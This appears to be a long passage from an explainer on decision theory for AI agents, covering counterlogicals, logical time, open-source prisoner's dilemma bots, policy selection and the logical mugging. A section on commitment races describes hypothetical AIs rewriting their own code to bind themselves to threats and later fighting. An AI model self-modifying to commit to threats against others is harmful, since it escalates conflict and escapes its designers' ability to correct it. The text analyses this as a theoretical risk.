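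Berto and colleagues reply that the two arguments hold different things fixed. To conclude that I got the sum wrong, we need only the question, my answer, and the fact that 11 isn't 13. To conclude that I got it right, we also need the rule that lowering one of the numbers by 1 lowers the sum by 1. But supposing that 5 + 7 is 13 already gives up part of ordinary arithmetic, and we have no reason to expect that rule to still hold. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, everyone holds the usual arithmetic fixed, so both conditionals about the largest prime are true.

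They also question Williamson's mental shortcut. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday". The shortcut can't explain why both seem false, because a person using it rejects one of the pair only after accepting the other.

This account handles the five-and-ten problem better. An agent that considers taking the ten can hold the rules of the game fixed and set aside the fact that its code outputs "take the five". The statement "If I took the ten, I would get $0" is then false, even though the agent will never take the ten. TDT's surgery on the output node works the same way.

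But the theory of impossible worlds doesn't determine which facts to give up. It allows for a world in which the agent takes the ten and gets $10, and another in which it takes the ten and gets $0. A further criterion is needed to make the first more relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) treats how to order such worlds by closeness to ours as an open question. Nolan suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. One apparent counterexample is a world just like ours except that one man's T-shirt is both white all over and black all over, which seems closer than a possible world with radically different laws of physics.

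Even if Nolan's principle is right, it is little help to an agent that is a deterministic program. Every world in which its code gives a different output on the same input is impossible, and the principle doesn't rank impossible worlds against each other. In conversation, context can rank them, because people usually understand what a speaker means to hold fixed. A program choosing between two bills has no listener to infer this, so its designer would have to state the rule for ranking them.

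### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, take a position between these two. They use "counterlogical" more narrowly, for conditionals whose if-clause breaks a law of logic. They think such conditionals can be false, but only when the speaker has changed the meaning of words like "not" and "or".

Kocurek and Jerzak model their account on the conditional "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too." It is false if it means that a change in Pluto's orbit would have changed theirs, but true if it means that a definition of "planet" broad enough to include Pluto would also include them. They therefore assess a sentence relative to both a world and a convention for interpreting words, and a conditional can shift either or both.

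They apply this to intuitionistic logic, a rival to classical logic that lacks the law that every statement is either true or not true. Suppose someone says that if intuitionistic logic were correct, a certain unsettled hypothesis about infinite sets would still be either true or not true. This sounds false because we start to use "or" and "not" with their intuitionistic meanings. With their classical meanings, the sentence is true, like every other conditional with a logically contradictory if-clause.

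This argument doesn't automatically carry over to mathematics or science. "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would go on as usual" seems false even when its words have their ordinary meanings. Kocurek and Jerzak still suggest that their approach extends to counterpossibles in general.

We could read "if the 10,001st digit of pi were even" as supposing that the phrase "the 10,001st digit" refers to another digit, such as the 10,000th, which is 8. Nesov considered a similar change, in which Omega edits the number of the digit but not the calculation, and so tests the agent on a digit that really is even. As in the earlier cases where Omega could have asked a different question, this doesn't require imagining different mathematics, but an agent that cares about the original bet may see no reason to pay.

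The approach is less useful when the agent considers its own options. Under a different convention, the act it will actually perform could count as "taking the ten", but the agent would still leave with $5. To choose well, the agent has to keep the meaning of "taking the ten" fixed and work out how much money it would have if its code produced a different output.

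## Which logical facts come first

Given a causal graph, a program choosing between two bills can calculate what each output would earn. TDT also requires the graph to have no loops. This is easy with one agent and one predictor, because an arrow can run from the agent's output to the prediction. When two agents try to predict each other, each has the same reason to put its own output first.

The game of chicken shows why the order of logical facts matters. Two drivers, A and B, head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. If B's decision depends on a prediction of A's, then A should go straight, because B will foresee it and swerve. If A's decision depends on a prediction of B's, then B should go straight for the same reason. A graph with arrows for both dependencies would contain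 a loop, and if each driver draws only the arrow that favors it, both go straight and crash.

### Wei Dai's submission game

In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described a game in which a causal agent seems to beat a TDT agent. Omega hosts three players. Two are AIs that run TDT and can't rewrite themselves, one of which wants paperclips and the other staples. You design the third. Omega shows the two TDT AIs your program's source code, then picks two of the three players at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Neither player knows which opponent it has.

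| Your program's payoff, then its opponent's | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Your program cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Your program defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose you submit a causal agent, which will defect. Each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent, which will choose as it does, and an even chance of facing your program:

- Cooperate: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5
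- Defect: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

Omega's AIs therefore cooperate, and your program earns 6. If you submit a TDT agent instead, everyone cooperates and it earns 5. With these payoffs, TDT agents cooperate unless the chance of meeting a defector exceeds 80%.

Dai concluded that you should submit a causal agent whichever decision theory you follow. If you had to play in person and could edit your own code, you would turn yourself into an agent that defects. Omega's AIs can't edit their code, so your change wouldn't imply that they change too. TDT would then fail Yudkowsky's own test of reflective consistency.

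Yudkowsky replied that the game lies outside the problems for which he had claimed reflective consistency, because TDT agents respond to how an opponent's decision depends on theirs, so different algorithms face different payoffs. He also asked what would happen if Omega's AIs resolved to defect against everyone whenever you submitted a causal agent. Your causal agent would then earn 1 and a TDT agent would still earn 5, so you would submit the TDT agent. But the threat works only if you choose your program in response to their policy. If they respond to your program instead, they do better by cooperating. Yudkowsky called the question of who acts first in such timeless negotiations an open problem, and he later said the key issue was that his theory was incomplete about logical order.

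Dai tried to settle the order by changing the game so that Omega builds its AIs after you submit your program. Omega includes your code among their fixed assumptions but tells them nothing about you. Yudkowsky answered that they could still infer that someone had designed the program and why. A piece of cardboard with "Defect" on it that nobody wrote does come first, since it doesn't respond to anything. But you submit a defector because you expect Omega's AIs to cooperate anyway, so your choice already depends on theirs.

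That answer doesn't cover defectors whom nobody chose. Another commenter imagined a population of TDT agents in which a random mutation makes one child, Bob, a causal agent. The others can't tell him apart from the rest. Bob earns 6 where a TDT child would earn 5, and no threat could have deterred the mutation.

Yudkowsky (2016) considered a larger version of the game in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*. In it, 99 agents follow a logical decision theory (his later name for the family that includes TDT and UDT) and one follows CDT. Each pair plays once, without seeing any code. With Dai's payoffs, each logical agent earns 98 × 5 = 490 and the CDT agent earns 99 × 6 = 594. If the logical agents all defected, each would earn only 99, so they have no reason to regret cooperating.

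His first defense replaces the causal agent with one that uses a slightly different logical theory and doesn't see its choice as linked to the others' choices. This agent would also earn 594, and it would still one-box in Newcomb's problem, so the advantage comes from being different from the other agents rather than from CDT in particular. His second defense is that the tournament is unfair, because a logical agent faces 98 opponents that mirror it and the causal agent faces none. He compares the tournament to a case where a $20 bill lies in the street, and Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the logical agent's algorithm outputs "pick it up". A causal theorist would call this fair, since the bill is equally available to everyone who passes.

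Yudkowsky conceded that even the orphanage case technically refutes the claim that logical theories do well on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT does. He also granted that the tournament looks like a fairly realistic situation in which a causal agent does better. This weakens the argument that agents should adopt TDT because its followers end up richer.

### Logical time

Dai suggested an order based on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B's decision comes first. B can treat A's decision as a response to its own, while A has to take B's as given.

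On this proposal, having more computing power can hurt. In chicken, an opponent who can't simulate you can go straight and rely on you to foresee it and swerve. Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never regret being able to compute more, since it can always compute less. He also thought that if both players want to come first, probably neither will. Commenters pointed out that coming second is sometimes better, as in war or rock-paper-scissors, where it helps to know what the opponent will do.

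Dai found a similar problem in his own theory. Suppose two agents that reason alike, though not identically, play the prisoner's dilemma one after the other, and the second can simulate the first exactly. After running the simulation, the second agent is certain of the first agent's move, so its own decision is no longer evidence about that move, and it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. Each gets 1, but they might have got 5 each if the second agent had known less.

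In 2018 Abram Demski gave a wider account of such cases under the name "logical time". He presented it as an informal aid to intuition and wasn't interested in a formal definition. Logical time is looser than the logical past, which is a set of nodes in a graph. It ranks one fact before another if the first can be worked out sooner or used to work out the second.

His first example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines the moves that would follow, sees that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game is never played, but the real game depends on its outcome, so the real game is later in logical time. Similarly, a predictor tries to be later than whatever it predicts, by simulating it or studying similar cases. Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later. In the game of chicken, they may compete to be earlier, because a driver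 can go straight if the other has to take that choice as given.

Game theorists usually avoid the question by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is best given what the others do. Demski points out that this in effect treats each player as choosing after the others.

He also claims that in logical time every game is a repeated game. Suppose two programs each have a million steps to decide. Each can first examine how the same two programs would play with only a thousand steps, or how similar programs play a simpler game. These smaller versions can serve as earlier rounds. A program can then play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move, even though the real game is played only once.

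The comparison with ordinary repeated games is imperfect because only one version of the game has real payoffs. If a program defects in that game, its opponent can punish it only if the opponent has thought further and foreseen the defection. A commenter also noted that the two players may have no reason to imagine the same series of earlier games. If one imagines games with shorter deliberations and the other imagines games with smaller stakes, they may reach different conclusions about what the other has "already" done.

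Even when the comparison holds, it doesn't determine what the players should do. According to a group of results known as the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, prove a version for agents with limited computing power. Their agents face a sequence of decisions, keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to act, and rely on those that yield the predicted rewards. Two such agents playing each other can converge to any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these patterns include steady cooperation, which gives each player 5, and others that give each barely more than 1.

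### Ordering facts by their proofs

In Demski's more exact picture, a theorem prover lists every theorem, shortest proof first, and a fact's place in logical time is when the prover reaches it. When considering an option, an agent would hold fixed the facts the prover reaches before the agent's decision and let later ones vary.

Ordering logical facts by proof length can fail when a predictor uses a stronger logic than the agent. Suppose the agent reasons from the axioms of arithmetic, and its decision takes a million lines to prove from them. The predictor reasons from the stronger axioms of set theory and finds a proof of the decision in a thousand lines. The agent can run the predictor's short search itself, so even arithmetic has a short proof that the predictor says "one box". The agent therefore places the prediction before its own decision, counts it as settled, and takes both boxes.

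The agent would correct this if it could prove that everything the predictor proves is true. But arithmetic can't prove even that set theory is consistent, so the agent can't infer from the predictor's output that the prediction is true. Someone who trusts the stronger logic can see that agents would do better if they treated the prediction as depending on them. Demski describes the model as having two dimensions of logical time. The agent is later in proof length, because it can consider longer proofs, and the predictor is later in logical strength.

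He thinks logical induction merges the two. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Because the prices must not let an efficient trader profit without limit, the reasoner has to learn to predict theorems before a slow process that proves them one by one reaches them. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes longer and longer to finish. If the reasoner kept pricing "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" at 90 cents for new values of *n*, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, gain 10 cents, and start again. So for large enough *n*, the price is close to $1 by day *n*, however far off the proof is. By a related argument, if set theory is consistent, a reasoner that starts from arithmetic learns to expect that set theory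 will yield no contradiction in proofs of up to any length it can compute.

A reasoner of this kind learns to predict what can be proved in a stronger logic, so facts need only one ranking, by how much computing it takes to predict them well. But the method's guarantees apply only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long that is, so the method doesn't determine which of two given facts comes first for a reasoner at a given moment.

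An agent and its predictor can still anticipate each other. Once an agent has settled into a reliable pattern, a logical inductor with far less computing power can forecast what it will do. Demski answers that the forecast always has some chance of being wrong. The later decision therefore adds a little information, so strictly speaking the forecast comes first.

This removes the loop, but TDT's difficulty remains. Omega's forecast now comes before the agent's decision in logical time, so an agent that held all earlier facts fixed would take both boxes. Logical time ranks facts by how soon a reasoner can learn them. Applying TDT requires knowing which facts would differ if the agent's output differed, and a fact that a reasoner can learn early may still depend on that output.

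The behavior of logical inductors in games supports the same conclusion. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* proves that inductors of similar strength that play each other repeatedly converge to correlated equilibria of the single-round game. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as though a shared signal recommended a move to each of them, and none would gain by ignoring the recommendation. For example, in chicken, one inductor might learn to go straight on even-numbered days and the other on odd-numbered days, so that they never crash.

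The proof assumes that, in the long run, a player can learn nothing about the others' moves from its own. This assumption fails if one inductor can simulate the other. A reader asked whether it holds in any interesting case, such as identical players, where one's own move seems to be strong evidence about the other's. The result doesn't favor cooperation either. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting has the higher payoff whatever the signal, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Demski remarked that these agents learn from many similar agents but consider only the payoff of the current decision, and so do worse even on that decision.

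### Committing before thinking

Being logically earlier can be an advantage, so an agent may want to commit itself before it has thought much. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this is dangerous for agents that choose solely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. In a game of Chicken between two of them, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window therefore makes the other swerve.

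"First" here refers to the order of each agent's own thoughts, not to clock time. As an agent thinks, it learns about the other's commitments and adapts to those it has learned about so far. In the game of Chicken, an agent that works out early that its opponent will go straight has to swerve. If it commits to going straight before it thinks about the opponent, an opponent that then predicts this has to swerve instead. Thinking longer would help both agents choose better commitments, but each gains by stopping sooner than the other.

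In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. The first counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, they fight. Both solutions are standard formulas for a fair division, but they can disagree. Suppose the AIs are dividing $10, of which the first can use at most $5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each could get, 5 to 10, which gives the first about $3.33 and the second $6.67. If each demands the share its own formula gives it, their demands total about $11.67, more than the $10 available.

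Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might not see this coming, because the pressure is to commit before they are wise enough to do so. He also thinks that comparisons with people are only partly reassuring, because a program can bind itself just by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to the threat. Adopting UDT resembles making a great many commitments at once, so an agent has to decide how long to think before adopting it, which amounts to choosing a policy at an early logical time. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem.

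In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky had already proposed that an agent should ignore most threats and respond only to offers that it wants others to make. His reason was that responding to threats gives others a reason to make them. This policy removes the incentive for many commitments, but both sides must agree on what counts as a threat. They might disagree, as the two formulas for a fair division show.

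Another suggestion is that an agent should not simulate its opponent until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, defended such a solution. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposal could keep a small conflict between commitments from growing into a disaster. Others have proposed a waiting period in which each side sees the other's commitment and can still withdraw its own. This could help agents who agree to the procedure, but it may start a new race over who withdraws.

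### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player has a program make its choice, and every program can read the others' code. The game therefore contains the loop that TDT's graphs forbid. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes four ways decisions A and B can be related: neither has information about the other, A responds to B, B responds to A, or each tries to respond to the other.

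Two programs that each begin by simulating the other will run forever, but they can avoid this by searching for proofs about each other instead. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. If C has a proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The programs' axioms are enough to prove this implication, so C does have a proof by Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. Both copies therefore find the proof and cooperate.

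The two copies of FairBot cooperate, although mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma because either player would gain by switching to defection. In an ordinary equilibrium, a player wouldn't want to change its move if it learned the other's. Each copy of FairBot actually has information about the other's move when it chooses, so a player who replaced FairBot with a program that defects would also lose the opponent's cooperation.

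The same reasoning can lead to a bad outcome. RaifBot defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. If "RaifBot defects against its copy" were provable, RaifBot would find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the two copies defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes of such a loop, and which one occurs depends on which statement the programs try to prove first. The post therefore recommends giving the proof search a list of acceptable outcomes in order of preference.

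Other loops have no consistent solution. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. If it could prove that its copy cooperates, the copy would defect, so no such proof exists as long as its axioms prove only truths. ContrarianBot therefore cooperates with itself, although it can't prove that it will. Some methods avoid a contradiction by answering questions inside an unstable loop at random, but those answers are uninformative.

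Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with a single agent. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and otherwise gives nothing. An agent that knew every mathematical truth would know its own choice, and whichever option it knew it would take, the other would look better. Their learning agent avoids this problem over many rounds. The hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.5. It must also not overestimate its rewards on average, so it has to actually receive 0.5, and only the first option gives that. The agent never has to decide whether its choice or its knowledge of the choice comes first.

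### Whether one order is enough

Scott Garrabrant, lead author on *Logical Induction*, has tried to keep a notion of time that has no loops. He thinks of time as causality, with arrows from earlier nodes to later ones, and considers it essential because learning and commitment happen over time. Physical time doesn't work for Newcomb's problem, but an agent can't ignore it either, because the agent is made of atoms in the scene, and someone simulating all those atoms would see Omega fill the boxes before the agent chooses.

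He hopes to remove the loops by separating coarse descriptions of a thing from detailed ones. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the agent's action comes first, then Omega fills the boxes, then the agent physically acts. This splits the action, which seemed to come both before and after the prediction, into two nodes. Similarly, when two copies of FairBot meet, an abstract proof that they cooperate comes before either program runs.

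Pearl's graphs don't easily allow for this. The exact movement of the agent's hand determines whether it took one box, so an ordinary graph would have an arrow from the detailed description to the coarse one, the opposite of what Garrabrant needs. Even if we reverse the arrow, we can add a second copy of the coarse description after the detailed one. The two copies always have the same value, and the probabilities don't determine which of them came before Omega's prediction. Garrabrant set aside the question of how an agent could learn the logical order. He suspected that the loop between two FairBots is an important part of the structure.

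No one has yet found a single order of logical facts that meets all of TDT's needs. Every reasoner reaches its conclusions in some order, but this order of discovery differs between reasoners and can put a prediction before the decision it depends on. An order of dependence exists where one side's choice can be worked out without the other's, as when Omega copies an agent that isn't trying to predict Omega. Where each choice responds to the other, the dependence is mutual. Garrabrant's distinction might still turn such loops into a graph that TDT could use, and nobody has shown that the loops are unavoidable. Current methods for handling them look for outcomes consistent with both programs and need a separate rule to choose among them if there are several.

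## How much of its knowledge a bounded agent should use

An agent with limited computing power keeps learning mathematics as it runs, and must decide how much of what it learns should affect its choices. If it always acts on its first guesses, it never corrects their errors, but acting on everything it has worked out makes it refuse bargains it would have accepted a moment earlier, such as Omega's bet on a digit of pi. Decision theorists have proposed several rules between these extremes, and their differences are easiest to see when all the rules are applied to the same two bets.

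### Two bets on one digit

Omega makes its usual offer about a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid if the digit had been even. A bookmaker also offers an ordinary bet on the digit. The agent can decline or name a parity, winning $1,000 if it is right and losing $1,000 if it is wrong.

The agent initially assigns 50% probability to each parity, and it has time to calculate the digit before deciding on either bet. To keep counterlogicals out of the comparison for now, suppose Omega predicts the agent by feeding the result "even" to the part of its program that decides whether to pay.

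| Rule | Total if even | Total if odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed logical prior, ignoring the calculation | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Fixed logical prior that trusts the calculation | $900 | $11,000 | $5,950 |
| Policy chosen after a short computation | $900 | $11,000 | $5,950 |
| Update on computations but not on observations | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Update on everything, with no earlier commitment | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
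| Update on everything, after committing to pay | $900 | $11,000 | $5,950 |

An agent that ignores its calculation of the digit pays Omega but declines the bookmaker's bet, because the bet looks worthless at even chances. An agent that updates on the digit always wins the bookmaker's bet. But it refuses to pay Omega when the digit is even, so it gets nothing from Omega when the digit is odd.

The averages can't settle the argument because they use the agent's starting probabilities. Compared with an agent that refuses Omega, one that pays and bets on its calculation is $10,000 better off if the digit is odd and $100 worse off if it is even. Someone who already knows the digit is even can look only at the first column and prefer to refuse.

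### Keeping the first guesses

In the first row of the table, an agent that keeps a fixed logical prior effectively refuses to learn. Yudkowsky rejects that reading of updatelessness and holds that an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. If the earlier self expected its calculations to be right, it would have wanted to bet on whatever they showed, which gives the payoffs in the second row.

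The agent can therefore use mathematics it didn't know at the start, as long as its starting probabilities favor doing so. But those probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the agent starts out 99.5% sure that the digit is even and thinks its later calculation will be no better than a guess. Paying Omega is worthwhile only if the probability of even is below about 99%, so the agent refuses. It also bets on even whatever the result of the calculation, and it ends up with $1,000 if the digit is even and −$1,000 if it is odd. It could play the same game with a thousand digits and lose about half its bets, even though it had calculated the right answer each time. It would stop ignoring its calculations only if, under its prior, a run of successful ones was also a reason to trust them.

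*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* makes a similar objection. Evidence may correct an ordinary agent's poor starting beliefs, but an updateless agent goes on honoring the commitments that those beliefs would have led it to make. If those beliefs cover mathematics, a single early mathematical error could leave it with a bad strategy permanently, and the post treats this as a reason not to build a robot that way.

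The damage this does depends on which earlier state of knowledge the agent goes back to, which is the choice that worried Carlsmith. Some updateless theorists would have the agent go back to before it existed, because others may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then know nothing about the universe except what it could establish by pure reason. The post suggests a remedy, a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent has become clever, but its author knew of no such prior.

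### Choosing a policy after a short computation

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed letting the agent think a little before it fixes anything. His agent uses a logical inductor, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it runs. If the inductor will have reached stage *n* by the time the agent must act, the agent decides as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*).
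2. It uses the probabilities from that stage to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an action.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, runs the inductor on to stage *n*, and does what the policy says.

At the early stage, the agent doesn't know the digit, so its best policy is to pay Omega when asked and to bet with the bookmaker on whichever parity the later probabilities favor. This policy gives the payoffs in the third row of the table.

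The result depends on the digit being too hard for the early stage. If the agent shortens that stage, it will pay Omega on easier digits too, but it will have to choose its policy from cruder beliefs and will take longer to settle on sensible policies. Demski considers this trade-off real, since anyone who wants to pay on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He found no principle for choosing *f*. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why the agent shouldn't run the inductor to a still earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), and let that determine how it uses stage *f*(*n*). The agent would then need a reason to trust that earlier stage.

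Policy selection also handles the weak predictor from the discussion of logical time, whose forecast the agent can work out before it acts. An agent that treats the forecast as settled takes both boxes. Under policy selection, the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to simulate the choice, so the agent chooses to one-box and the predictor fills the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can do slightly better by one-boxing just over 95% of the time.

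In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Policy selection recommends planting them if the agent's existence is still uncertain at the early stage, when the policy is chosen. But a designer might reasonably include axioms about the agent, or the data from its senses, in the inductor's starting information. The agent could then infer that it exists before choosing a policy, and would see no reason to plant flowers.

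The proposal also changes the question about counterlogicals. Someone outside a decision problem can see what would happen if a different agent were in it. An agent inside the problem can't make that substitution, but it can do something similar by reasoning from its own earlier state, when it knew less, and using ordinary conditional probabilities to ask what each policy would lead to. Different early stages give slightly different answers, and Demski thinks none of them is uniquely correct.

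Policy selection probably fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. To learn what untried policies are worth, the agent occasionally picks one effectively at random. A troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses on one of these trials, so the agent should cross deliberately.

But suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It will then cross only on trials, and the troll will blow up the bridge each time. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and avoids the bridge except on trials, when the explosions seem to confirm its belief. A shorter early stage only delays this, because the early stage must also grow as *n* grows. Demski had not checked the argument in detail but was fairly sure of the conclusion.

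Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" that solves more problems at once than any other he knew of. The agent is stuck with the policy it selects, though that policy may be clever enough to imitate better ones. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively consistent, and he thought policy selection was unlikely to provide one.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

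Another rule, used in Dai's first version of UDT, lets the agent use whatever it calculates but not update its original probabilities on what it observes. One defender likes that this rule never discourages clear thinking, so an agent has no reason to stop thinking early to win a commitment race. The agent would still cooperate in the common problems that resemble Newcomb's. It would lose money in logical muggings, but the defender doubts that these are common and prefers that loss to the confusion of ignoring known mathematics.

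The claim about clear thinking is a little too strong. In the two-bets case, an agent that follows this rule can expect $4,950 if it never calculates the digit and $1,000 if it does. If it sees Omega coming, it has a reason not to calculate the digit. The defender answers that the agent could commit itself in advance or build another agent to deal with Omega.

Nesov's calculator case tests where computation ends and observation begins. On a test, you must say whether Q, the value of a long formula, is even. You can't work it out yourself and have no reason to favor either answer, so you type the formula into a calculator that is right 99% of the time. It shows "even". Omega then asks you to consider the situation in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula, and offers to write an answer of your choice on the test sheet in that situation.

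Before you used the calculator, the probabilities were:

| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Q is odd | 0.5% | 49.5% |

An updateless agent looks only at the column for "odd". Q is odd in 99% of that column, so the agent tells Omega to write "odd". But the formula is the same in both situations, so its value can't change with the display. If you are 99% sure that Q is even, it seems you should conclude that the other calculator was wrong and tell Omega to write "even".

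One reader combined these considerations. Writing "even" has a 99% chance of helping, in which case only 1% of calculators would show "odd", and a 1% chance of hurting, in which case 99% of calculators would show "odd". Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result for both cases, so the reader chose "odd" as the less risky answer. Others thought that Omega hadn't said enough about what it changes. They thought you should say "even" if Omega changes only the display, and "odd" if it repairs a fault in the calculator's workings.

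A rule that treats computations and observations differently gives no single answer, because the agent observes the result of a computation on the display. The agent writes "odd" if the display counts as an observation and "even" if it counts as the agent's own computation. Drescher's theorem prover, which displays its results on a screen, raised the same difficulty for Yudkowsky's distinction between proof and observation.

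The classification also matters in the two-bets case. An agent that reads the digit from a reliable external calculator treats it as an observation, so it keeps its original 50% probability, pays Omega, and bets on what the display shows. It averages $5,950. If the calculator is part of the agent's own program, the average falls to $1,000. An agent that expects to meet Omega would therefore prefer to use an external calculator, even though it would learn the same digit either way.

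The rule's defender thinks the boundary is clear enough, because once we specify the agent's prior and the channel that delivers its observations, everything it works out internally counts as computation. Another commenter noted that unlimited computing power would remove all uncertainty about mathematics but not all uncertainty about the physical world. Both points help define the rule, but neither explains why an agent should pay Omega when it learns the digit from outside and refuse when it computes the digit itself.

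In a variant from Nesov's discussion, you get your answer from a process that is wrong once in a trillion times. In the other situation, you have only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows the opposite answer. An updateless agent still tells Omega to write what the old calculator shows. Since no proof is absolutely certain either, this suggests that an agent's proofs may be no more usable in the other situation than its observations.

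### An agent that already knows the digit

Someone who had discussed the logical mugging with Demski argued that a powerful enough agent can do better than any row in the table. The argument uses a universal inductor, a logical inductor that has been given no theorems. It can still reason about arithmetic or any other consistent theory by conditioning on that theory's theorems. If we take the probabilities it approaches as it runs forever and condition them on a long enough run of binary digits from a mathematical constant, the correct value of a distant digit gets a high probability.

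In this version of the mugging, Omega asks for $1 if the distant digit is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid on a 0. When the digit is 1, the agent is nearly sure that Omega won't ask, so a policy of paying on request costs it almost nothing. It adopts that policy and collects the $2. When the digit is 0, it adopts a policy of refusing and keeps its $1. In the two-bets case, an agent like this would get $1,000 on an even digit and $11,000 on an odd one.

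With this approach, the agent never gives up money for a world that doesn't exist, but the approach works only if Omega tests the policy the agent chose after learning the true digit. If Omega instead supposes from the start that an odd digit is even, the simulated agent adopts a policy of refusing, and the real agent gets nothing from Omega.

The author doubts that Omega can make this supposition properly. A universal inductor sets its probabilities by combining a huge number of trading strategies, which calculate the digit in many different ways. Some use encrypted programs or random sampling, and others check their own work for interference. To make them all calculate the wrong digit, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics. If it changed only the obvious calculations, two inductors that act alike could get different payoffs because one hides its calculations better. The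 author concludes that the mugging is unfair in Yudkowsky's sense, because it rewards an agent for how it thinks instead of what it does.

One commenter objected that the logical mugging is supposed to use a digit that the agent can't work out in advance. Another gave a version in which Omega doesn't need to imagine false mathematics:

- At first, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about whether the digit is odd. Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if it turns out to be odd, and fixes this number as *p*.
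- Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability *p*. If it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

If Omega forecasts correctly, an agent that will pay expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 at the start, while one that will refuse expects $0. Omega only has to make an ordinary forecast under uncertainty. The universal inductor's trick therefore removes the reason to pay, but only for an agent that knows the digit before it settles its policy. An agent that learns the digit after Omega has made its forecast still faces the original question.

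### Relying on commitments

An agent that updates on everything can still collect from Omega if it commits itself, or writes a suitable successor, before it calculates the digit. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* favors a version of this called "Son of EDT", in which the agent starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to choose policies for its future self. It should do well in problems like Newcomb's if it expected to face them, which the post presents as a reasonable standard.

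Unlike an agent with a fixed prior, a self-modifying agent can base each new commitment on the mathematics it has learned so far. It might also have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should change itself at all, but nothing guarantees this. If it can edit its code from the moment it starts running, it may make commitments while it still knows almost nothing, and so make the same mistakes as an agent with a fixed prior. The post suggests letting an agent modify itself only if someone can undo the changes and restart it.

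The agent is then effectively doing policy selection, and the moment it first rewrites itself determines the early stage. Nobody has to choose *f*, but this accidental timing may be no better than a chosen one. EDT agents also have reasons to replace EDT, so the agent may make a series of increasingly strange changes and end up with a policy that is hard to understand. The post suggests that people could probably still analyze its behavior on the problems that matter most to them.

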